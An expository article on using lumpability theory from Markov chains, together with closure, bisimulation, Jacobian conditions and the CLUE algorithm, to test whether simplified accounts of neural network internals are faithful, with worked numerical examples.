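# Testing whether simplified models of neural network internals are faithful, using lumpability theory

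## What it means for a simplified account of a network to be faithful

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Researchers usually work with simplified models of a network's internals because the full computation is too large to follow. A simplified model can reproduce the network's outputs and still misdescribe how the network computes them. Lumpability theory, a branch of probability theory, addresses the related problem of when a system's many states can be merged into a few so that the merged system follows a rule that depends only on the merged states. The theory began with Markov chains, which move at random between states with probabilities that depend only on the present state. Its conditions for merging states might serve as a test of simplified models of neural networks.

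### Layers and activation states

A neural network is a calculation that passes lists of numbers through layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights set during training, adds up the results and applies a simple function to each sum, often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each position in the resulting list is roughly one neuron, and the whole list for one input is the network's activation state at that layer. A language model works on text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has a separate list for every token at every layer, so each of its activation states belongs to one layer and one token position.

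*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes networks as learned algorithms that transform activations in a series of steps. It divides reverse engineering such an algorithm into three stages: breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and checking those hypotheses. Lumpability would be used in the third stage.

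A faithfulness test checks a coarse account, which is a simplified model of a network's internals with fewer states or variables than the network has. For example, the Transformer Circuits Thread's *Circuit Tracing* studies an 18-layer language model through a "replacement model", in which more interpretable components replace some of the original ones. The faithfulness of such accounts can matter in practice, because Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, applies interpretability methods to real models to detect unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning.

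### Why matching outputs is not enough

A tiny network with a known design makes the difficulty concrete. It comes from *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), and it has four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each either +1 or −1. Its task is to decide whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer has four neurons:

$$\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad \text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad \text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

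Exactly one of the first two neurons equals 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ, and both equal 0 if they agree. The other two neurons do the same for $c$ and $d$. A single neuron in the second layer adds the four values, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. The sum reaches 2 only when both pairs differ, so the final value is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise.

The researchers then trained a cross-layer transcoder to imitate this network. A cross-layer transcoder is a substitute component whose early features can contribute directly to the outputs of all later layers, and its training favours solutions with few active features. The transcoder reproduced the network perfectly on all sixteen inputs, but it did so as a lookup table, without the network's two-step calculation. Four of its first-layer features each responded to one of the four input combinations for which the answer is yes and set the final output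 directly, while none of its second-layer features ever became active.

One such one-step version is the sum of the four expressions $\text{ReLU}(\pm(a-b)\pm(c-d)-3)$, one for each choice of signs. On the sixteen inputs, this sum equals the output of the two-layer network, but the two can differ on other inputs. At $a=2$, $b=-1$, $c=d=1$, the network's first neuron equals 2, the other three equal 0, and the final output is 1, whereas the one-step formula gives 0. The two can also differ on the original sixteen inputs if someone sets the four first-layer neurons to zero. The network then outputs 0 for every input, but the one-step formula doesn't use those neurons, so it still gives 1 wherever the answer was yes.

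Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish two standards in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the network's. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that explanatory faithfulness comes in degrees and is relative to a particular distribution of data. Explanatory faithfulness is the standard that matters for safety claims, because these usually extend to inputs that nobody has tried, and an account with the wrong steps may fail on those inputs.

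In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) thinks that comparing a simplified account with the network one step at a time helps a good deal in judging whether it is faithful. Many algorithms produce the same sorted list, but two that agreed on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm. Olah also shows that this comparison does not fully guard against unfaithfulness. He trained a transcoder to imitate a single layer that computes absolute values, and made one data point recur in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature dedicated to that point, although the layer does not treat it differently from other points.

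### The commuting square

Comparing the network's steps with the account's requires a coarse map, which is a function that assigns each activation state to a state of the coarse account. Each state of the account is called a macrostate and represents all the activation states that the map assigns to it. The account's purpose is set by the observable, the quantity it must preserve, such as the probability that a language model produces a forbidden output.

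Picture a square with an activation state at its top left corner. Along the top edge the network takes one step, which leads to the next activation state at the top right. Down each side runs the coarse map, from activation states to macrostates. Along the bottom edge the coarse account takes its own step, from one macrostate to the next. There are then two ways to get from the top left to the bottom right. One can let the network step and then simplify, or simplify first and let the account step. The square commutes if both routes end at the same macrostate from every starting point. With $f$ for the network's step, $g$ for the account's step, and $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for the coarse maps before and after, the condition is

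$$\pi'(f(x)) = g(\pi(x)) \quad \text{for every activation state } x.$$

Erik Jenner puts this condition at the centre of his *Research agenda*, a proposal for a general theory of how to abstract computations.

A suitable $g$ exists only if no macrostate contains two activation states that lead to different macrostates. This property, called closure, means that the next macrostate depends only on the present one. If transitions are random, closure requires that the probability of each next macrostate depend only on the present macrostate.

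For the four-input network, a coarse map that sorts the sixteen inputs by whether $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$ passes. It yields four macrostates of four inputs each, and all the inputs in a macrostate lead to the same output. Sorting the inputs by how many of their values equal +1 fails. The inputs (+1, −1, +1, −1) and (+1, +1, −1, −1) both contain two, but the first leads to 1 and the second to 0, so no choice of $g$ can match both outputs.

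In a language model, "next" can refer to the next layer or the next token. The step to the next layer is a fixed calculation, but attention brings in information from other token positions, so the activation state at one position does not by itself determine its successor. The step to the next token is probabilistic because the text could continue in many ways.

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, treat closure as the distinguishing feature of software. When a computer executes c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, not on the electrons in the transistors. They also connect closure to lumpability. A programmer designs this independence into a computer, but training does not guarantee it in a network. *Information-Theoretic Reduction of Markov Chains* (2022) notes that for any fixed way of merging states, the chains that satisfy the lumpability condition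 perfectly form a null set, so a chain picked at random would almost surely fail. This does not rule out closure in a trained network, which is not a random pick, but it does make small violations the normal case. Jenner likewise expects most useful abstractions to be leaky. The closure defect is the size of the violation, measured by how far the next macrostate differs from the account's one-step prediction.

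A simplified account can pass the test without explaining the network. Jenner points out that an account passes trivially if it keeps every detail of the network or merges everything into a single macrostate. To exclude these cases, he would require the account to be as small as possible and to help predict chosen aspects of the output. But an account can meet both requirements and still be trivial if the coarse map itself runs the rest of the network and records the final answer as the macrostate. The account then only has to leave its macrostate unchanged at every layer. The square commutes, the macrostates are few and the prediction is perfect, but the account explains nothing because the coarse map does all the computation. Jenner allows that his criteria may need additions. A limit on the complexity of the coarse map looks like the obvious one.

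The choice of activation states to test also matters. In the network above, copies of the inputs remain available after the first layer, so a coarse map could look up the answer from those copies. The square would then commute on all the reachable states, meaning the activation states that some permitted input produces. It would not commute on the damaged state, which is unreachable and has the four neurons at zero and the inputs intact.

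More than one account can meet the condition. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute whether two inputs differ, then enumerated its sub-networks. They found 85 that performed this task perfectly. Each could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, giving more than 45,000 interpretations in total, and every one met a commuting condition like the one above. Testing for closure is therefore better at ruling out a wrong account than at identifying the right one.

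### Explaining a part or describing the whole

Jenner also distinguishes between explaining part of a network fully and describing all of it coarsely. Work on the circuit that GPT-2 small, an early language model, uses to identify indirect objects is of the first kind. It explains one behaviour in detail on a narrow set of sentences and leaves out the rest of the network. Saying that a chess network searches over moves, with one module proposing moves and another evaluating positions, would be an example of the second kind. Jenner compares the first kind to a chapter of a book, which fixes some of the text exactly and leaves the rest open, and the second to a summary, which constrains the whole book but not the wording of any page.

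Lumpability concerns coarse descriptions that sort all of a network's activation states into groups, including states the researcher did not have in mind. This is attractive for safety work, where the neglected cases are often the worrying ones. But such an account preserves only its observable, so one that perfectly tracks the probability of a forbidden output may be useless for predicting anything else about the text.

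### Merging neurons or merging activation states

Merging neurons and merging activation states are subject to different conditions. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) merges groups of neurons within a layer, replacing each group with one neuron in a smaller network. To merge without error, the neurons in a group must have the same activation function, the same bias (a constant added to the sum of a neuron's weighted inputs), and the same total incoming weight from each group in the previous layer. The neurons in a group then take equal values whenever the neurons within each group of the previous layer do.

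Merging activation states means grouping whole lists of numbers. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the next layer uses only their sum. The activation states (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2) can then share a macrostate, because each sums to 4 and so has the same effect on the next layer. The two neurons are still not copies of each other, and replacing them with one neuron with a shared value would misdescribe the first two states. The condition for merging here depends on what each state leads to, whereas Prabhakar's depends on incoming weights.

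The two operations also produce different kinds of results. When two neurons always have the same activation, removing one makes the network smaller without erasing any distinction between its states. The result is still a neural network, and its activation states may be just as hard to interpret. A coarse account in the sense of the commuting square erases distinctions on purpose. Theorems about one operation therefore do not apply to the other without further argument.

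### What could count as evidence

Several kinds of evidence can help show whether a coarse account is faithful. Theorems establish what closure implies and how errors build up when closure is only approximate. Tests on weights apply to every input, but so far they mostly concern merging neurons. Recorded activations show whether the current macrostate predicts the next one on the inputs that someone has run. Interventions change the activation state directly. Causal abstraction, the most widely used framework for judging simplified models, uses interventions to test whether matching changes to the network and the account have matching effects. Systems with known answers, such as the four-input network, show whether a test catches a false account. Proofs about a particular network could cover inputs that nobody has run, which a safety claim would often need to cover.

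Lumpability is still only a candidate test for neural networks. Its theorems are sound for the systems they describe, but there appears to be no published lumpability test of a large language model's internals. The nearest attempts involve small models. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026), Abdullah X trained two-layer transformers (the architecture behind most language models) on sequences from a random process with four hidden states. He sorted the activation states into four clusters and compared the rates of movement between clusters with the true probabilities. When the visible tokens were good evidence of the hidden state, the match was fairly close, with an error of 0.114 against 0.379 for shuffled labels, where 0 is perfect. However, an untrained transformer had an error of 0.120, so most of that structure came from the input and the architecture rather than learning. When the tokens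 were poor evidence, the clusters did no better than shuffled labels. X regards a Markov description of the full transformer computation as unsupported.

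## Theory: when merged states of a Markov chain obey a law of their own

A Markov chain consists of a set of states and a table of probabilities. The entry $P(x,y)$ is the probability that a chain in state $x$ will be in state $y$ one step later, so each row adds up to 1. The chain also needs a starting distribution, which gives the probability of each state at the outset.

A partition puts each state in exactly one block. The blocks are the macrostates, and the rule that assigns states to blocks is the coarse map. Recording only the current block at each step gives a new random sequence, which may depend on its own past in complicated ways. *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) treats the loss of the Markov property (dependence on the present state alone) as the typical result of merging states.

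A language model fits this setting if the state includes everything that affects the next step. When each step moves to the next layer, the state must include the activations at all token positions, and each row of the table has a single 1. When each step produces the next token, the state must include the whole text so far.

### Ordinary lumpability

The standard condition for merging states comes from John Kemeny and Laurie Snell, who also coined the term lumpability, according to *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability* (2012). It requires all states in a block to have the same total probability of moving to each other block. For every pair of blocks $A$ and $B$,

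$$\sum_{y\in B}P(x,y)=\sum_{y\in B}P(x',y)\quad\text{for all }x,x'\in A.$$

This is ordinary lumpability, also called strong lumpability. The shared total is $Q(A,B)$, the probability that the merged chain moves from $A$ to $B$. The blocks form a Markov chain with these probabilities from every starting distribution if and only if the condition holds. Crane, Holroyd and Russell (2026) set out this equivalence in *Coupling Markov Chains with a Common Image Chain*. For a deterministic calculation, where every row of the transition matrix has a single 1, the condition means that all states in a block lead to the same next block, which is the simplest form of closure.

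A chain with three states shows how the condition works:

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.2&0.3\\0.1&0.6&0.3\\0.2&0.2&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

Let block $A$ contain states 1 and 2, and let block $B$ contain state 3. States 1 and 2 behave differently inside the block, but the chain stays in $A$ with probability 0.7 from either one (0.5 + 0.2 or 0.1 + 0.6) and moves to $B$ with probability 0.3. From state 3 it moves to $A$ with probability 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The merged chain is therefore

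$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.3\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

The merged chain's predictions stay correct over more than one step. Starting from $A$, its probability of being in $B$ two steps later is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.39. The full chain gives the same probability from either state 1 or state 2.

If the second row is changed to (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), the probability of moving to $B$ is still 0.3 from state 1 but becomes 0.4 from state 2. Let $q$ be the probability that the chain is in state 2, given that it is somewhere in $A$. The probability of moving to $B$ is then $0.3+0.1q$, which depends on the past because $q$ does. A chain that has just arrived from $B$ is equally likely to be in state 1 or state 2, so $q=0.5$ and the probability of moving back to $B$ is 0.350. If it stays in $A$ for one more step, $q$ rises to 7/13 and the probability to about 0.354. With longer stays the probability approaches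 0.359. The time already spent in $A$ therefore helps predict the next move, because it gives evidence about which state the chain is in.

There are methods for bounding the error these small differences cause, but the differences would be easy to miss. Counting how often the altered chain moves from $A$ to $B$ over a long run gives about 0.354, which looks like an ordinary transition probability. The same counting works for any partition of a chain that settles into a long-run distribution, so a table of movement rates between clusters of activation states is not evidence of closure.

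Lumpability depends on both the chain and the partition. In both versions of the chain, one can merge states 1 and 3 instead, because each moves to state 2 with probability 0.2. So the original chain has two correct coarse descriptions, and neither is a refinement of the other. Only the one that merges states 1 and 3 remains correct after the change to the second row.

### Exact lumpability

Exact lumpability concerns the probabilities of entering the states of a block. For every pair of blocks $A$ and $B$, including the case where they are the same block, it requires

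$$\sum_{x\in A}P(x,y)=\sum_{x\in A}P(x,y')\quad\text{for all }y,y'\in B.$$

The chain above fails this test because the total probability of entering from within block $A$ is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 for state 1 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 for state 2. Changing the second row to (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) makes both totals 0.6. State 3 leads to states 1 and 2 with probability 0.2 each, so the new chain is exactly lumpable. It is not ordinarily lumpable, because the probability of moving to $B$ is 0.3 from state 1 and 0.5 from state 2. Neither condition implies the other, as Romanello, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Lumpability-Driven Taxonomy of Strong and Weak Stochastic Bisimilarities*.

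Merging works for the exactly lumpable chain, even though the hidden state affects the next block, because the history of blocks gives no clue to whether the chain is in state 1 or state 2. Suppose the chain starts in either state with equal probability. If it is still in $A$ after one step, the two states are again equally likely, and the same is true after any sequence of blocks that ends in $A$. The probability of moving to $B$ is therefore always 0.4, the average of 0.3 and 0.5.

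Crane, Holroyd and Russell express the contrast in terms of independence. Given the present block, future blocks are independent of the present state under ordinary lumpability, while under exact lumpability, with a suitable starting distribution, the present state is independent of past blocks.

The two conditions also preserve different information about the long run. Romanello and colleagues work with chains in continuous time, where rates replace step probabilities, but their results have direct counterparts here. Ordinary lumpability gives the correct long-run probability of each block, but not of the states inside it. For the original chain, the merged table gives 4/7 for block $A$. That total consists of 5/21 for state 1 and 7/21 for state 2, but this split cannot be calculated from the merged table alone. Under exact lumpability, all states in a block are equally likely in the long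 run. Block $A$ of the exactly lumpable chain has probability 1/2, so each of its two states has probability 1/4.

Some authors define exact lumpability more broadly, requiring only that the states of a block keep fixed relative probabilities from step to step, even if they are not equally likely. Crane, Holroyd and Russell note that, under this definition, a chain that can reach every state from every other and starts in its long-run distribution is ordinarily lumpable if and only if the same chain run backwards is exactly lumpable. The original three-state chain shows why the broader definition is necessary, since its reversal keeps states 1 and 2 in the ratio 5 to 7.

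Both conditions are commuting squares. Let $M$ be the coarse map written as a matrix, with a 1 wherever a state belongs to a block, and let $W$ be a matrix whose rows give the relative probabilities of the states inside each block. Then the conditions are

$$PM=MQ\quad\text{(ordinary)},\qquad WP=QW\quad\text{(exact)}.$$

The ordinary condition starts from a single state, whereas the exact condition starts from a block, spreads it over its states in fixed proportions, and compares distributions. A claim about what a network will do on a particular input starts from a particular activation state, so it needs the ordinary condition. (The incoming condition has another use in merging neurons, with weights in place of probabilities.)

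### Weak lumpability and changes in the inputs

Weak lumpability requires only that the blocks form a Markov chain from at least one starting distribution. If a chain is ordinarily lumpable, its blocks form a Markov chain from every starting distribution. If it is exactly lumpable, they do so from starting distributions with the right proportions inside each block. Some weakly lumpable chains are neither ordinarily nor exactly lumpable.

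Kemeny and Snell proved, as Peng (1996) reports, that if a chain can reach every state from every other and is weakly lumpable, then its long-run distribution is one of the starts that work. Checking such a chain for weak lumpability therefore requires testing only that start. The altered chain with second row (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) has no start that works. Block $B$ contains only one state, so what happens after a visit to $B$ does not depend on the start, and the conflicting probabilities of 0.350 and 0.354 reappear.

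*Weak lumping of left-invariant random walks on left cosets of finite groups* (Crane, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2024) discusses two card shuffles, treating the order of the deck as the state and the top card as the block. In the random-to-top shuffle, the dealer moves a randomly chosen card to the top. The next top card is equally likely to be any card in the deck, whatever the current order, so the chain is ordinarily lumpable. In the top-to-random shuffle, the dealer puts the top card back at a random position. The next top card is then either the same card or the second card, so the chain is not ordinarily lumpable, because the top card alone doesn't determine which card is second. But if the deck starts in random order, the second card is equally likely to be any of the others, and earlier top cards don't help predict it.

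If a deck of $n$ cards starts in random order, then under either shuffle each card has probability $1/n$ of being on top next, regardless of which cards were on top before. Someone who sees only the top card therefore cannot tell the shuffles apart. But a player who knows the starting order can predict the top card very well under the top-to-random shuffle, while that knowledge doesn't help under the random-to-top shuffle.

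The same problem could arise when researchers test a coarse account of a neural network on recorded activations. The dataset determines the proportions of activation states within each macrostate, and an account can look closed because those proportions happen to be right. New users or an attacker can change the proportions without changing the network. In the exactly lumpable chain, block $A$ leads to $B$ with probability 0.4 if states 1 and 2 are equally likely at the start. If new inputs put the chain in state 2 nine times out of ten, the probability rises to 0.48. If $B$ stood for a forbidden output, the account would understate the risk on those inputs.

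*Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024) notes that exact lumpability does not by itself guarantee a zero-error reduction, because its definition does not mention the starting distribution. Ordinary lumpability is safer for predicting blocks because it places a condition on every state. But a researcher who checks that condition only on recorded states has no guarantee about unrecorded ones.

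### Bisimulation

Computer scientists reached much the same condition by asking when two states of a system are equivalent. Two states are bisimilar if every move from either one has a matching move from the other, and matching moves lead to bisimilar states. Larsen and Skou extended this idea to random systems in 1991. Probabilistic bisimulation groups states into classes so that, for each action, all states in a class have the same total probability of moving to each class. With only one action, this is ordinary lumpability. Prabhakar's bisimulations for neural networks relate neurons rather than activation states.

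The actions matter when a system receives inputs as it runs. Suppose states $s$ and $t$ belong to the same block. From $s$, input $a$ leads to block $B$ and input $b$ keeps the system in its current block, whereas from $t$ the effects of the two inputs are reversed. If a fair coin toss decides the input, the probability of moving to $B$ is 0.5 from both states. Ordinary lumpability then allows them to share a block, but probabilistic bisimulation does not, because they respond differently to $a$. If $a$ later arrives nine times out of ten, the probability of moving to $B$ becomes 0.9 from $s$ and 0.1 from $t$.

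An account that satisfies ordinary lumpability therefore holds for any starting distribution, but it may fail when later inputs change if the transition probabilities were averaged over those inputs. This would matter for a chatbot, whose users keep adding text that the model did not generate. An account that has to hold for any user should satisfy the condition separately for each possible input.

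Backward bisimulations compare states by their incoming probabilities. Feret, Koeppl and colleagues (2010) used one in *Lumpability Abstractions of Rule-based Systems* to simplify models of protein signalling, including a model with 76 rules and 2,768 molecular species. They proved that their way of merging states is sufficient for weak lumpability, and that the behaviour of individual species can be recovered from the merged model, which ordinary lumpability does not generally allow.

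### Informational, causal and computational closure

Lumpability theory starts from a Markov chain. Rosas and colleagues consider a more general process, which may depend on its whole past, and ask when a sequence of macrostates is self-contained. They define three kinds of closure.

Informational closure means that the detailed past of the system is no better at predicting future macrostates than the past macrostates are. If $X$ is the detailed process and $Z$ is the sequence of macrostates, the condition is

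$$I(\text{past of }X;\ \text{future of }Z\mid\text{past of }Z)=0.$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity helps predict another. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025) uses this condition to define an emergent level.

Causal closure compares two ways of grouping the past. The first groups detailed pasts together if they give the same probabilities for all future macrostates. The second applies the same rule to pasts recorded only as macrostates. Causal closure holds if the two groupings correspond one to one, so that every distinction that matters for future macrostates is already visible in the macrostates. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the concept across several sciences, describes causal closure as the ability to control a system at the macroscale without any lower-level information. But the definition uses only predictions,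 and Rosas and colleagues caution that it supports conclusions about interventions only if the detailed process is fully observed.

Computational closure is defined using ε-machines. The ε-machine of a process is its simplest predictive model, and each state of the machine groups together all the pasts that imply the same thing about the process's future. A sequence of macrostates is computationally closed if its ε-machine can be obtained by merging states of the detailed process's ε-machine.

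Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. Both imply computational closure, provided that the coarse map depends only on the present state and not on earlier ones. Computational closure does not imply the other two, and a chain with four states shows why:

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5&0&0\\0&0&0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5&0&0\\0&0&0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Block $A$ contains states 1 and 2, and block $B$ contains states 3 and 4. If the chain starts in each state with equal probability, the blocks behave like a series of fair coin tosses. The ε-machine of a coin toss has a single state, which can be obtained by merging all the states of any other machine, so the blocks are computationally closed. But states 1 and 3 always lead to $A$, and states 2 and 4 always lead to $B$. The current state therefore determines the next block, so informational closure fails by one bit,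 the largest amount possible with two blocks.

This chain is exactly lumpable but not ordinarily lumpable. A researcher who tests only whether earlier macrostates improve the prediction will find that they don't, and the coarse account will seem fine. The failure appears only when the researcher tests whether the activation state improves the prediction.

Rosas and colleagues show that ordinary lumpability implies informational closure for a Markov chain that is in its long-run distribution, can reach every state from every other, and doesn't run in a fixed cycle. The reverse holds if the blocks also form a Markov chain. This extra condition is necessary because informational closure allows predictions to use earlier blocks. In one of their examples, the states follow the cycle $a\to b\to c\to d\to a$, with $a$ and $b$ in one block and $c$ and $d$ in the other. The present block alone does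 not determine the next one, but the last two blocks do, and the detailed state adds nothing, so the blocks are informationally closed even though the chain is not ordinarily lumpable.

An account like this fails the one-step test of closure, but it may be acceptable if its predictions can use earlier blocks as well as the current one. Treating each pair of successive blocks as a single macrostate would make it pass the test.

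Computational closure corresponds to weak lumpability in the states of the ε-machine. Like weak lumpability, it can fail after a small departure from the long-run distribution. It is therefore too weak a condition for a safety claim that has to hold on new inputs.

Rosas and colleagues also give an example of a neural network whose macrostates are provably closed. A Hopfield network is a simple model of memory in which neurons take the values +1 and −1 and the weights store a set of patterns. The macrostate is a list of overlaps $Z^\mu$, one for each stored pattern $\mu$, which measure how closely the network's present state matches that pattern. If $p_j^\mu$ is the value of neuron $j$ in pattern $\mu$, the total input to the neuron is

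$$h_j=\sum_\mu p_j^\mu Z^\mu.$$

The inputs fix the probabilities of the next state, so the current overlaps are enough to predict the next ones. This is an example of computation at a higher level than individual neurons. But the proof relies on a formula that builds the weights from the stored patterns. Training a language model provides no such formula, so researchers would have to find the macrostates and then test them.

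A closed macrostate can also be uninteresting. If one part of a system is pure noise, independent of its own past and of everything else, it is informationally closed because nothing can predict it. Its ε-machine has a single state, which is how Rosas and colleagues identify such cases as trivial.

The theorems of Rosas and colleagues assume discrete states and statistics that do not change over time. They do not apply directly to a forward pass through a neural network, because activations are effectively continuous and each layer applies a different calculation. Rosas and colleagues also acknowledge that ε-machines are difficult to estimate from data for large systems. The ordinary lumpability condition is easier to adapt because one can state it separately for each layer, with one coarse map for the layer's input and another for its output.

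## Theory: preserving a chosen observable through the layers of a network

To state closure for a whole network, let $f_1,\dots,f_N$ be its layers, let $p_l$ be the coarse map for the activation states that enter layer $l$, and let $p_{N+1}$ be the map for the final activation states. The account is closed if every layer has a function $g_l$ such that

$$p_{l+1}(f_l(x))=g_l(p_l(x))\quad\text{for every activation state }x.$$

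The account must also preserve the observable $o$, so the last macrostate has to determine it: $o(x)=h(p_{N+1}(x))$ for some function $h$. Applying the closure condition one layer at a time then gives

$$o(f_N(\cdots f_1(x)))=h(g_N(\cdots g_1(p_1(x)))).$$

Anyone who knows the first macrostate can therefore work out the observable without running the network. If the account has to work from every starting state, checking single steps is also no stricter than necessary. Argyris, Lluch Lafuente and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Minimization of Dynamical Systems over Monoids* for systems that repeat one step, with coarse maps that combine the variables in each block of a partition. In that setting, the reduced system follows the original from every starting state if and only if the one-step condition holds.

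### The trivial solution

The trivial account in which the coarse map runs the rest of the network has a simple formula. It labels each activation state with the value of the observable that the network will eventually reach from it:

$$p_l(x)=o(f_N(\cdots f_l(x))),\qquad p_{N+1}=o.$$

Running layer $l$ does not change where the computation will end, so $p_{l+1}(f_l(x))=p_l(x)$, and the closure condition holds at every layer with $g_l$ as the identity function.

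No closed account that preserves the observable can be coarser than the trivial account. If two activation states share a macrostate in any such account, the functions $g_l,\dots,g_N$ and $h$ take them to the same final value, so they also share a label in the trivial account. A search for the smallest closed account therefore always ends at the trivial one if it does not restrict the coarse maps. Jenner's requirement that an account be as small as possible favours this trivial solution. Causal abstraction has a matching triviality result for unrestricted maps.

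Computing the trivial map at the first layer requires all of the network's computation, but near the end it requires little. If a simple formula can compute the final answer from the activation states at layer 20 of a 30-layer network, and from those at every later layer, then it is a real finding that the network has settled its answer by layer 20. Closure therefore needs a limit on the complexity of the coarse map at every layer.

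### Linear coarse maps

One such limit is to allow only linear maps, $p_l(x)=L_lx$, where $L_l$ is a matrix with fewer rows than columns. Each row is a direction in activation space, and its product with $x$ is a macro-variable, a weighted sum of the neurons' values. The macrostate is the list of all the macro-variables. A linear map can compute only weighted sums, so it cannot perform the remaining layers' computation itself.

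Ordinary lumpability has this form. If the system's state is the probability distribution over a Markov chain's states, each row of $L$ adds up the probabilities in one block. General linear maps allow any weights, including negative ones, and let a neuron contribute to several macro-variables.

Other limits are possible. Argyris and colleagues also combine variables by multiplication or by logical operations. In one of their examples, three variables that are each true or false follow the rules

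$$x_1\leftarrow x_2\text{ or }x_3,\qquad x_2\leftarrow x_1\text{ or }x_3,\qquad x_3\leftarrow(\text{not }x_3)\text{ and }(x_1\text{ or }x_2).$$

The single variable "$x_1$ or $x_2$" can replace $x_1$ and $x_2$ because its next value depends only on itself and $x_3$. However, the mathematics of linear maps is more developed and applies more directly to a network's weights.

Restricting the maps to linear ones still leaves some useless solutions. Pogudin and Zhang (2021) point out in *Interpretable exact linear reductions via positivity* that an invertible matrix only changes the coordinates, and that some systems have weighted sums that never change, such as the total amount of a molecule in a sealed container. A constant macro-variable is closed but usually uninteresting. Constrained lumping addresses this second problem by requiring every observable to be a weighted sum of the macro-variables.

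This requirement affects which observables are practical for a language model. The model computes a score for each token, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. Leaving aside normalisation, each logit is a weighted sum of the final activations, so the difference between two logits, which gives the relative odds of two tokens, depends on a single direction in activation space. The probability of one token is harder to preserve because it depends on the differences between that token's logit and every other token's. A linear account that reproduced this probability exactly would have to keep all those differences. With a large vocabulary they usually span the whole activation space, which would leave no states to merge even at the last layer. Comparing a forbidden token with one particular alternative is therefore a much better starting point.

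### The Jacobian condition

Genyuan Li and Herschel Rabitz worked out in 1989 when a linear map gives a closed description of a chemical reaction system. Their condition uses the Jacobian $J(x)$, the matrix of slopes that shows how a small change in each variable at $x$ affects each variable of $f(x)$. It also uses the kernel of $L$, which consists of all the changes $z$ that the coarse map ignores, so that $Lz=0$. The condition is that every Jacobian sends the kernel into itself:

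$$LJ(x)z=0\quad\text{for every }x\text{ and every }z\text{ with }Lz=0.$$

A change that is invisible now must remain invisible after the next step. *Lumping of reaction networks* (Eilertsen, Romanovski and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. A function $g$ with $Lf(x)=g(Lx)$ exists exactly when adding an invisible change $z$ to $x$ never alters $Lf(x)$. If it never does, the slope of $Lf$ in the direction $z$ is zero everywhere. Conversely, if the slope is zero everywhere, moving any distance in that direction leaves $Lf$ unchanged.

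The same argument applies to a network whose layers have different maps. The condition becomes $L_{l+1}J_l(x)z=0$ whenever $L_lz=0$. Equivalently, every row of $L_{l+1}J_l(x)$ must be a weighted sum of the rows of $L_l$. We can use this second form to work backwards, since the directions an account keeps after a layer determine which ones it must keep before it.

### The CLUE algorithm

The condition has to hold at every $x$, so checking it directly would take infinitely many tests. Ovchinnikov, Pérez Verona and colleagues (2020), in *CLUE*, reduce it to a finite number of tests for systems whose equations are polynomials. They split the Jacobian into constant component matrices, one for each product of variables that appears in it:

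$$J(x)=J_1m_1(x)+\cdots+J_Km_K(x).$$

They prove that a set of directions satisfies the condition at every $x$ if and only if it satisfies it for each of the matrices $J_1,\dots,J_K$. CLUE then finds the smallest constrained lumping as follows:

1. Begin with the directions of the observables as the rows of $L$.
2. Multiply each row by each component matrix.
3. If a product is not a weighted sum of the existing rows, add it to $L$.
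4. Repeat until a full round adds nothing new.

The result is the smallest possible because the algorithm adds only what the condition requires. Ovchinnikov and colleagues developed the algorithm for differential equations but note that it works equally well for systems that change in discrete steps.

One of their examples has three variables. Read as a step from one state to the next, it is

$$x_1\leftarrow(x_2+2x_3)^2,\qquad x_2\leftarrow4x_3-2x_1,\qquad x_3\leftarrow x_1+x_2.$$

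Its Jacobian has three component matrices, $J_1$, $J_2$ and $J_3$, which go with the constant 1, with $x_2$ and with $x_3$. Multiplying a row $(u,v,w)$ by each of them gives

$$(u,v,w)J_1=(w-2v,\;w,\;4v),\qquad(u,v,w)J_2=(0,\;2u,\;4u),\qquad(u,v,w)J_3=(0,\;4u,\;8u).$$

If the observable is $x_1$, the first row of $L$ is (1, 0, 0). Multiplying it by the three matrices gives (0, 0, 0), (0, 2, 4) and (0, 4, 8). The second product is new, and the third is just twice the second, so CLUE adds only (0, 2, 4). Multiplying this row by the matrices gives (0, 4, 8) and two rows of zeros. Nothing new appears, and the algorithm stops with two macro-variables, which one can write as $y_1=x_1$ and $y_2=x_2+2x_3$. They follow the rule

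$$y_1\leftarrow y_2^2,\qquad y_2\leftarrow2y_2.$$

The states (1, 2, 0.5) and (1, 1, 1) both have $y_1=1$ and $y_2=3$. They lead to different states, (9, 0, 3) and (9, 2, 2), but both of these have $y_1=9$ and $y_2=6$.

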